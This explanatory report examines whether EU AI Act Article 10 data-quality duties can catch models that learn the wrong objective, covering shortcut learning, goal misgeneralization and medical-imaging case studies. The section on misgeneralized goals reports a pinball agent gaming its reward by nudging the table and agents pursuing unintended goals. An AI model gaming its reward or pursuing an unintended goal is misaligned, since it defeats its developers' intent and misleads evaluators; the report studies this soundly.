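# Can legal data-quality obligations catch models that learn the wrong objective?

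## What does it mean for a model to learn the wrong objective?

In machine learning, developers supply data and a training procedure searches for a rule that fits it, instead of the developers writing the rule themselves. The rule it finds may differ from the one they intended and still give good answers on the examples they collected. For example, an image classifier may identify horses by a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture. It has then learned a wrong objective, but its scores will look fine until it is given pictures of horses without the tag.

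Some laws regulate AI partly through its data. For example, Article 10 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act sets quality requirements for the data used to develop high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices and hiring tools. How much such requirements can do about wrong objectives depends on how models come to learn them.

### Fitting and testing a model

In supervised learning, every example pairs an input with a label, such as a photograph with the word "horse". The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training measures the mismatch between the model's outputs and the labels as a single number (the loss), shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Reinforcement learning uses numerical rewards instead of labels. An agent collects rewards by acting in an environment, often a simulated one, and training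 makes the actions that led to more reward more likely.

Neither procedure contains a description of the intended rule. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a model that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The model receives images and labels, but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird.

Developers usually divide their data into three sets, and the legal definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page follow that practice. Developers use training data to fit the learnable parameters. They use validation data to tune the settings that are not learned in training and to guard against overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones of the same kind. Testing data are for an independent evaluation, which should confirm the system's expected performance before it goes on the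 market.

The test produces a score, which for yes-or-no tasks is often the AUC ("area under the curve"). *Classification*, a lesson in Google's machine-learning course, explains the AUC as the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.0. A pneumonia model with an AUC of 0.9 ranks the sick patient above the healthy one in nine out of ten such pairs. The AUC depends on the patients as well as the model, so the same model can score 0.9 at one hospital and far less at another.

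The source of the test cases therefore matters a great deal. Developers most often shuffle one collection of examples and set part of it aside as an internal test. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not a model whose wrong rule works throughout the source. If two rules give the same answer on every input the source produces, they will get the same score on any test set drawn from it, however large. Only inputs from elsewhere, on which the rules disagree, can distinguish them.

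An external test uses data from somewhere else, such as another hospital or another make of camera, where the rules may give different answers unless the new source shares the old one's quirks. External tests are still the exception in medical imaging. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images, and could confirm independent external validation in 173 of them (24.5%).

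### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the data but not in every setting where the model will be used. *Navigating Shortcuts* instead defines a correlation as spurious if the feature plays no part in solving the task as intended, however strong the link. On either definition, the data alone don't show whether a correlation is spurious. For example, water in the background is a spurious cue if the task is to classify birds by their bodies, but a good one if the task is to classify them by habitat.

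The survey also separates spurious correlations by origin. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water. Others come from how people gathered the data, as when one photographer signs all the waterbird pictures and nobody signs the landbird pictures.

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation, so it works on the usual test data but fails when the correlation no longer holds. Researchers had run into shortcuts for years under separate names, among them "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that could supposedly count but was in fact responding to its questioners' faces. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) were the first to describe the idea in general terms. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, they argued that many apparently unrelated failures of neural networks were symptoms of this one problem.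 The vocabulary still has not settled, and the title of *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses several of the names.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrated the problem with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network easily learned to sort new images from the same source. When they moved the shapes to other positions, its performance fell to random guessing because it had learned to sort by location. At least three rules fit the original images, based on the object's shape, its position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). No test on images of the same kind could show which rule the network had learned, a situation researchers call underspecification.

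The toy case also shows how a shortcut differs from overfitting. An internal test exposes an overfitted rule because the rule fails on new examples from the same source as the training data. A shortcut still works on those examples, so the model passes the test, and its score is a correct estimate of how it will do on more data of the same kind.

### The horse and the photographer's tag

The best-known real example comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs in twenty categories. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an older type of classifier that condenses local image patterns into a long list of numbers and uses a linear boundary to classify the image. They computed heatmaps showing which pixels contributed most to each decision. For many horse pictures, those pixels were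 on a source tag in the lower left corner, well away from the horse.

About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the benchmark's makers collected the images automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark. No one noticed the tags in the benchmark for almost a decade.

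A heatmap alone is suggestive evidence, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when they cut out the tag, and it labelled a photograph of a sports car "horse" when they pasted the tag onto it. Four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, and a cluster analysis of the heatmaps showed that the classifier also used other strategies, including one that detected the horse and rider and another that detected hurdles and other features of show jumping.

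The researchers compared this classifier with a neural network. On the benchmark's horse pictures, the two scored 80.45 and 81.60 in average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks the right images first, and the difference was not statistically significant. Removing the tag left the network's output virtually unchanged. The benchmark scores therefore did not reveal that only the classifier relied on the tag.

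### Misgeneralized goals

In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of learning a shortcut is learning the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. In one, an agent was trained on a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

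*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a more exact definition. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system trained on correct feedback meets a new setting where it has the capabilities needed to reach the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The paper provisionally counts a system as capable of a task if developers could quickly tune it to do the task, compared with training one from scratch. Behaviour is consistent with a goal if it amounts to doing that task well without further tuning. The definition does not require the system to have an inner representation of a goal, or a desire.

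Their running example is an agent in a simulated 3D world that earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a bot that always visited them in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot just as skilfully, avoiding every obstacle, and collected negative reward, even though its inputs included the reward it was receiving.

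An agent that is simply incompetent behaves differently. When the researchers flipped the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. This is a failure to generalise, but it doesn't reveal a goal. The agent also lost less reward this way, since standing still usually carries no penalty, while following the wrong guide carries a large one.

A badly specified reward is a separate problem. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play an Atari pinball game by nudging the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch, without using the flippers. The designers may not have wanted that, but the game score was the reward, and the agent maximised it. One way to tell the two problems apart is to score the unwanted behaviour with the training reward. The pinball trick scores highly, so the reward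 was at fault, whereas following the wrong guide scores terribly, so the reward was right and the agent learned a different objective from it.

Langosco and colleagues concede that the line between a wrong goal and a missing ability is harder to draw for classifiers. One could say that the horse classifier pursued tags, or that it was poor at recognizing horses. The choice matters little here, because "wrong objective" covers both shortcuts and misgeneralized goals. In both cases, training feedback rewarded two rules equally and the system learned the unintended one.

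### Present, readable, used

A cue can be present in the data without the model using it. The two horse classifiers suggest this, but they are not a controlled comparison, because the neural network was trained first on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and then on the 2012 edition of the benchmark. The stars and moons are a clearer example. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which scans the whole image with the same small filters, would not have taken the location shortcut, even if trained on the same images with the same correlation in them. They therefore distinguish the "shortcut opportunity" in a dataset from the way a model combines features into a decision.

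The same gap exists inside the model. Researchers often look for information there with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the output depends on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, mentions that the information could be left over from earlier processing and unused by any later step.

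*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between what models encode and what they use on 230,697 chest X-rays. Probes could read a patient's sex from the models' representations with an AUC of 0.942. When the researchers subtracted the part of the representation that predicted sex and refitted the classifiers that detect findings such as pneumonia, the classifiers' average AUC fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifiers' average by 0.018, the largest drop for any attribute tested. These results show that how easily a probe can read an attribute is a poor guide to how much that attribute matters to the classifiers. They don't prove that sex plays no role, because the subtraction removes only linear traces and a small neural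 network could still recover sex afterwards.

Language models show a similar pattern. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truthfulness from Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and broke the model's internal activity into thousands of features. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with up to 27% for features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output, and 1% for random features. The contrast was smaller over five repeated runs, 10.5% against 5.9%, and the result comes from one probe on one fairly small model.

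Even when a cue is present in the data, can be read from the model's representation and accompanies unequal performance, it may not be the cause of that inequality. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) examines a skin-condition model that missed acne more often in older patients. Acne patients in the training data were on average 18.6 years younger than the rest, and the model's representation contained substantial information about age. But when the researchers trained versions with more or less age information, the unfairness did not change systematically with it (a rank correlation of −0.177, p = 0.07). This result is fairly borderline, since they counted −0.224 as evidence of a shortcut in a chest X-ray model. Still, inspecting the ages in the dataset could not have shown whether an age shortcut caused the unfairness.

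A data-quality duty focuses on the training examples, but the failure is in the rule the model learns from them. How much can anyone tell about that rule by inspecting the examples?

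## What does the law require of training and test data?

Article 10 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act mainly binds providers, the companies and public bodies that develop high-risk AI systems. If a system involves training a model, its training, validation and test data must all comply. For other systems, such as those whose rules people wrote by hand, only the test data must comply.

Paragraph 2 of the article governs what providers do with their data, while paragraphs 3 and 4 set standards for the data themselves. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) revised the article in July 2026 and postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

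### What providers have to do with their data

Paragraph 2 requires "data governance and management practices" that suit the system's intended purpose, and lists eight subjects for them to cover. The horse classifier's photographs are a convenient example for testing this wording, although the classifier was never a high-risk system.

| Point | Subject | What it could mean for the horse photographs |
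| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | Design choices | Deciding to classify whole photographs, margins included |
| (b) | Collection and origin of the data (for personal data, also the original purpose) | Recording that the pictures came from Flickr |
| (c) | Preparation, such as labelling and cleaning | Labelling the animals, and perhaps cropping out the tags |
| (d) | Assumptions about what the data measure and represent | Writing down that the label "horse" depends on the animal in the picture |
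| (e) | Availability, quantity and suitability of data | Checking that there are enough horse pictures |
| (f) | Examination for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination | Probably nothing, since a missed horse harms nobody |
| (g) | Measures against the biases identified under (f) | Nothing, if (f) turned up nothing |
| (h) | Gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance with the Act, and ways to address them | Checking whether pictures of other things carry the tag too |

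Point (d) comes closest to the problem. If a provider writes "we assume the pneumonia label reflects what is visible in the lungs", a colleague can check that assumption, for instance by looking for other differences between the images of sick and healthy patients. However, the text only requires providers to formulate assumptions and does not expressly require them to test those assumptions. The assumptions also concern what the data represent, and a provider can be right about that and still train a model that relies on the wrong part of the image.

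Point (f) covers a shortcut only if the underlying correlation counts as a "bias" with one of the listed effects. Article 10 does not define the word. On a narrow reading, it means unequal treatment of groups of people, so a scanner's mark on an X-ray would not be a bias. On a broader reading, it includes any systematic distortion, so the mark would count if it would make a model miss disease at another hospital, since that affects patients' health. The reference to health and safety somewhat favours the broad reading, but it is also consistent with the narrow one, because a model that works less well for women than for men can also damage health.

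Point (h) concerns data gaps that prevent compliance with the Act, so it depends on the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and robustness. In the stars-and-moons images, for example, no star appeared at the top left. If a similar gap made a high-risk system fail when objects moved, the missing images would arguably be a shortcoming under (h). But somebody has to think of the missing combination first, and any dataset lacks an enormous number of combinations, most of them harmless.

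### What the data have to be like

Paragraph 3 requires data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative". Providers must also keep the data complete and free of errors, but only "to the best extent possible". The data must have "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the people or groups on whom the provider intends to use the system.

Both qualifiers are important. Large datasets almost always contain some errors, so an absolute ban would be impossible to obey. The data need only be sufficiently representative, and the article gives no figure for what is sufficient. The Commission's summary of Article 10, which appears above the legal text on its website, omits both qualifiers and calls for datasets that are "relevant, representative, and free of errors". The summary is not legally binding, and a provider who relied on it would think the duty stricter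 and simpler than it is.

Paragraph 3 also requires the data to be assessed in view of the system's intended purpose, which the provider determines. An intended purpose is a use, such as detecting pneumonia on the chest X-rays of adults. Article 10 has no term for the rule the model is intended to learn, such as detecting pneumonia from the lungs. Data can therefore be relevant, representative and correctly labelled for finding pneumonia while containing a cue that allows a model to find it without using the lungs.

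Providers may meet the criteria with a combination of datasets, so each dataset doesn't have to be representative on its own. This is practical, since few hospitals see every kind of patient, but combining datasets can also create a spurious correlation. Suppose one hospital supplies mostly X-rays of sick patients and another supplies mostly X-rays of healthy ones. The pooled data may match the patient population well, but any visible sign of which hospital took an X-ray will predict the diagnosis.

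Paragraph 4 requires data to reflect the particular features of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will operate, as far as its intended purpose makes this necessary. This matters for shortcuts because they typically fail when the setting changes. Data from a single university hospital would be hard to defend for a system meant for clinics across Europe, but might be fine for a system meant only for that hospital. A model that relied on the hospital's quirks could work there for years and then fail when the hospital bought a new scanner.

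Paragraphs 2 to 4 of Article 10 also cover test data, so a provider cannot test on whatever data is convenient. This is probably the article's most useful feature for catching a wrong objective, because a test set that reflects the real setting of use can expose a rule that works only in the training source. But the article doesn't require an external test, and internal test data share the quirks of the training data.

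### Sensitive data and Article 4a

To check whether a model works equally well for different groups, a provider needs to know who belongs to which group. European data protection law restricts the use of this information when it falls into "special categories" of personal data, such as health and ethnic origin. The AI Act makes an exception, which the 2026 amendment moved from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a.

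Providers of high-risk systems may use special-category data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must secure the data, keep them from other parties, record why they needed them, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Article 4a also extends the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, but it expressly does not oblige them to look for bias. The European Parliament and the Council explain in the preamble that the exception should be available before the high-risk duties start, so that providers can prepare.

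This exception helps with cues tied to a sensitive attribute. For instance, a provider that suspects a hiring model of relying on ethnic origin can hardly test this without some record of ethnic origin. The exception makes no difference for cues such as a watermark or a scanner's mark, which nobody needs special permission to examine.

### When the rules apply

Sources give different dates for the adoption of the amendment because the procedure had several steps. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The entry for *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives 8 July as the date of signature. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a page by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, treats that as the date of adoption. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July,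 according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a notice by the law firm Cuatrecasas, and it entered into force on 27 July.

Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. The legislators justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late.

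Many existing systems will not be subject to the data duties. The Act's high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A hiring tool that learned a shortcut in 2026 could therefore remain in use at private companies without anyone having to examine its training data under Article 10.

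The duties for regulated products may also change before they start. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, including the data requirements in Article 10, because a product's own legislation gives equal or better protection. The EU has already exempted machinery from the Act's direct data requirements and told the Commission to add corresponding ones to the machinery regulation.

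### The draft standards

Article 10 does not specify how a provider should measure representativeness or decide whether it is sufficient. Harmonised standards are supposed to provide these details. Once a standard is cited in the Official Journal, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing two standards relevant to Article 10.

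One of them is prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets. Work on it began in September 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. Under the scope published in StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*, the standard is to include metrics for the representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness of training, validation and test data.

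James Davenport, who leads the responsible working group, outlines the June 2025 draft standard in his slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025). The draft has chapters on governance, raw data, annotations, the release and maintenance of datasets, and their use in AI. The chapter on use gives special attention to the "semantic independence of testing data", a phrase the slides don't explain. If it means that test data must differ from training data in more than the individual examples, the standard could push providers towards external tests, which Article 10 itself doesn't do.

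The other draft, prEN 18283, deals with bias. Its outline in Davenport's slides includes examples of bias, a process for assessing datasets and methods for reducing bias in raw data and annotations. The heading on measures of bias carried the note "help welcomed". The draft's scope is wider than that of Article 10(2)(f) in one respect. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* describes it as covering bias in the model as well as in the data, including bias that the provider does not want "according to their specification of the AI system". If a provider specified that a pneumonia model should rely on the lungs, the draft would plausibly cover a model that relied on a scanner's mark instead.

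Neither the published scopes nor the headings in Davenport's outline mention spurious correlations or shortcuts, though the chapter with examples of bias could still discuss them. Outsiders cannot easily check, because all ongoing standardisation projects are confidential until the public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

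Progress has been slow. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the committee circulated a working draft of the bias standard in March 2026. Both drafts were still under development in July, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. The Official Journal has cited a related standard, EN 18286, which the Commission announced on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). But EN 18286 covers a company's quality management system, and following it doesn't show that any particular dataset is good enough.

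### What Spain's regulator advises meanwhile

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a guideline on Article 10 for companies that don't want to wait for the standards. The guideline is not binding, and it predates the 2026 amendment, so it still discusses sensitive data under Article 10(5).

Much of the guideline covers routine data quality. It lists eighteen dimensions, such as accuracy, completeness, balance and representativeness, with sample formulas for each. Most of the formulas are simple proportions, such as the number of wrongly labelled examples divided by the total. A provider could compute all of them for the horse photographs without learning anything about the tags, because none measures how closely an irrelevant feature correlates with the label.

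AESIA's advice on relevance could mislead a provider. It explains that relevant features can be those that predict the target well, and gives the example of a credit model whose developers remove height and weight from the data because neither correlates with credit history. By that test, the photographer's tag was relevant because it predicted horses well. A relevance check that relies on correlation will tend to keep spurious cues, especially the strongest ones.

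The guideline does describe the problem elsewhere, under other names. It warns that a system built on data from a single source may do well on test data from that source and much worse on data from a new one, which is how people usually discover a shortcut. Its list of sources of bias also includes confounding variables, which influence two other variables and so create a "spurious association" between them. This is the closest the guideline comes to the terms used in shortcut research, but confounding is only part of the subject, because a cue can also follow the label by accident or because of how people gathered the data.

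The most useful advice for finding a shortcut is in an annex on treating bias, which AESIA describes as going beyond the data. According to the annex, analysing the training data can reveal some biases but not all, because the analysis "is limited by the evaluator's knowledge". The annex also recommends testing the system itself. Some tests look for objectionable correlations between individual inputs and the system's outputs, while others use external data, which can reveal a bias that works through an indirect cue. These tests need a trained model, so this guideline on the EU's data article relies on model testing to find the problems that data analysis misses.

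### Three questions for each case

Most of the documented cases of wrong objectives predate Article 10 or come from research systems that it would never cover. They can still serve as a test of the wording if one asks of each:

1. Would the duty, as worded, have flagged the problem?
2. Could anyone have known about the problem before training?
3. What in fact revealed it?

The first question is about the law and the second is about what was possible, and their answers can differ. A dataset may satisfy every legal criterion and still contain an obvious cue, or a duty may cover a problem that nobody could have recognised in time. The third question guards against hindsight bias, because once researchers have found a cue, it is easy to believe that any competent audit would have found it.

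Checking the horse photographs against paragraph 3 would probably have revealed no problem, since the labels were correct and the pictures were typical of their source. The provider's best chance of finding the problem would have been to write down its assumptions under point (d) and then check them, although the article does not expressly require the check. This could have been done before training, because the tags were visible and a simple count would have shown how common they were among the horse pictures. In fact, a heatmap of the trained classifier revealed the problem.

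## Does representative data prevent shortcuts?

Article 10 requires data to be "sufficiently representative" but does not define the term. People use "representative" in at least three senses, and how well representative data protects against shortcuts depends heavily on which one is meant.

### Matching a population and covering it

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that, in statistics, a sample is representative if it contains a population's key characteristics in similar proportions. For example, if 2% of the X-rays at the clinics that will use a system show a collapsed lung, about 2% of the X-rays in the dataset should too. The white paper adds that nobody can show that a sample is representative without knowing the population's distribution.

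A dataset can also be representative because it includes the population's variety, whatever the proportions. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) calls this "coverage". People usually apply coverage to subgroups, such as age bands or ethnic groups. A provider might collect as many X-rays from people over 80 as from people in their forties, to measure performance in both groups. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) finds a similar ambiguity in machine learning, where "representative data" can mean data that matches the population's proportions or data from which a model can learn patterns that generalise.

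A stricter kind of coverage includes combinations of features. For the horse classifier, it would require pictures of horses without a photographer's tag and pictures of other subjects with one. A dataset can contain many horses, cars, tagged pictures and untagged pictures but no tagged cars.

Article 10 fits the first two senses best because it mentions statistical properties and groups of people, but not combinations of a cue and a label.

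A dataset that matches the population reproduces every correlation in the population. Suppose a cue and a disease can each be present or absent. The correlation between them depends only on how common each of the four combinations is. A large random sample has these combinations in about the same proportions as the population, so it has about the same correlation. This is true even of cues that nobody has thought of, and collecting more data only brings the sample's correlation closer to the population's. Matching does remove correlations that arose from the way people gathered the data and don't exist in the population.

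Including every subgroup in the data doesn't necessarily help either. If the cue accompanies the disease in both sexes and all age groups, adding more patients from any group leaves the correlation in place.

### COVID-19 models and their mismatched sources

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models in the same way to see what they learned. The positive images came from an online collection of 408 X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in scientific publications. The negative images came from 112,120 X-rays collected at a single US hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center.

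Every systematic difference between the two sources therefore coincided with the diagnosis, so a model could get the right answer by recognising the source. The models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. The gap remained when the researchers used simpler networks, and when they counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

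Heatmaps often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, and the style of these markers differed between the sources. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

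This is the best case for Article 10. A provider would have to address the data's origin under paragraph 2(b), and could hardly argue that cropped journal figures reflect the setting in which a hospital would use the system. Anyone could have found the problem before training by tabulating source against diagnosis, since two of the four cells would have been empty. The researchers were suspicious because of how the data had been assembled, according to the Allen School (2021), their computer science department at the University of Washington. But they needed the external test, the heatmaps and the edited images to show what the models had learned.

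Some other datasets would have been even easier to fault because they were not representative of the adults a hospital would want to test. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) lists studies whose images without COVID-19 came from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were on average over 40. A model could have separated the two classes by ribcage size.

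DeGrave and colleagues built a second dataset that they expected to contain fewer spurious correlations. Its positive and negative images all came from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, and the same research team had published them. But the models again did well on internal tests and poorly on external ones.

Ben Ahmed and colleagues got a similar result after cropping the images to the area around the lungs, which should have removed many of the markers. Their model for telling COVID-19 from other pneumonia had an internal AUC of 1.00 and an external AUC of 0.38 when the two classes came from Germany and the United States. When both classes came from Valencia, the internal AUC was 0.96 and the external AUC was 0.63, which was better but still poor.

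The Valencia data might well have passed a check for representativeness, at least for a system meant for Valencia, because the images showed real patients from that region. However, the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods. Tabulating source against diagnosis would again have produced two empty cells. The external test revealed the problem. A data check could have caught it too, but only if it compared the origins of the two classes, which Article 10 does not expressly require.

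Even data from a single hospital can have this problem. In *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, Castiglioni, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) used chest x-rays from 115 COVID-19 patients at one Italian hospital and 115 patients without the disease at the same hospital a year earlier. They matched the two groups by age and sex, but staff had taken 87 of the COVID-19 images at the bedside, compared with 16 of the others. The hospital's records were enough to show this imbalance, although the researchers did not test whether their classifier relied on it.

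External tests can also miss shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning, which influenced their models, appeared in both the American and Spanish datasets. They also showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either correlates with COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a model that relies on it will keep part of its score. They did not show that their COVID-19 models used sex this way, but an external score alone can't establish how well a model detects disease in the lungs.

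### How adding a hospital can add a cue

A provider worried about relying on one hospital might add a second, making the data more varied and arguably more representative. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

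The table gives the AUC on different test images for three pneumonia models: one trained on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both.

| Test images | Trained on NIH | Trained on Mount Sinai | Trained on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.717 | 0.733 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.695 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | 0.773 | 0.862 | 0.931 |
| Indiana | 0.725 | 0.756 | 0.815 |

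The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test but no higher than 0.805 on either hospital separately, about the same as the models trained on one hospital. The pooled score was higher because the AUC measures how often a model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one. With these prevalences, nearly three quarters of such pairs consist of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH, and knowing the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

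A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. Metal tokens in the corners gave strong clues, but cropping them out would not have hidden the hospital. In a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in an image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

The researchers tested whether the difference in prevalence was responsible by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the model scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the rise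 in the internal score is clear.

Adding the second hospital created the cue, because signs of a hospital's identity can't help distinguish sick patients from healthy ones when every image has them. The model trained on both hospitals still had the highest score in Indiana, so pooling was not necessarily a mistake. The main harm was that the model's internal score greatly overstated how well it would do elsewhere.

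Pooling can also make the model itself worse. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined pairs of four chest X-ray datasets for nine different labels. They split the test patients into four groups, sick and healthy at each of the two hospitals, and measured accuracy in the group where it was lowest. In 43% of the 108 settings, that accuracy fell when they added training data from the second hospital, even though two of the four groups came from that hospital.

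Article 10's requirement for representative data probably wouldn't have flagged the pneumonia model, because both hospitals supplied X-rays of real patients and the combined data was more varied than either hospital's alone. If a system were intended for exactly these two hospitals, its training data could even match its population perfectly, and the correlation between hospital and disease would be a true fact about that population. But that correlation still wouldn't help a doctor at either hospital decide which patient has pneumonia.

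Before training a pneumonia model, a developer could have seen the difference in prevalence and trained a hospital classifier to show that the networks could recognise the hospital. Zech and colleagues instead compared the internal and external scores first and planned the hospital classifier afterwards.

They also found that a network could distinguish images taken on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Using data from only one hospital would therefore not have ruled out such cues, and the researchers noticed these visual differences only when they looked through the images by hand.

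### Chest drains

In the cases so far, the correlation came largely from how people assembled the data. Chest drains are a harder case because the correlation comes from ordinary medical care. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. A drain on an X-ray is therefore good evidence of a pneumothorax, but of one that doctors have already found and treated.

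In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model trained on the NIH X-rays. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. About 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, so the easier cases dominated the overall score. The model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on a diagnosis.

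A made-up example shows why a representative sample doesn't prevent this. Suppose a hospital takes a perfectly representative sample of 1,000 of its X-rays:

| | Drain | No drain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsed lung | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No collapsed lung | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 89 | 911 | 1,000 |

The rule "a drain means a collapsed lung" is right for 80 sick patients and 891 healthy ones, so its accuracy is 97.1% (971 of 1,000), but it misses all 20 untreated patients. With 100,000 X-rays in the same proportions, its accuracy would still be 97.1%, and it would miss 2,000 untreated patients.

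A rule that ignores drains and uses the appearance of the lungs might detect 85% of collapsed lungs and correctly clear 92% of the other patients. It would find 17 of the 20 untreated patients, but its accuracy would be lower than the drain rule's, at 91.3%, and its AUC slightly lower, at 0.885 against 0.895 (counting ties as half). A developer who chose between them by either score would pick the drain rule, which is useless for finding new cases.

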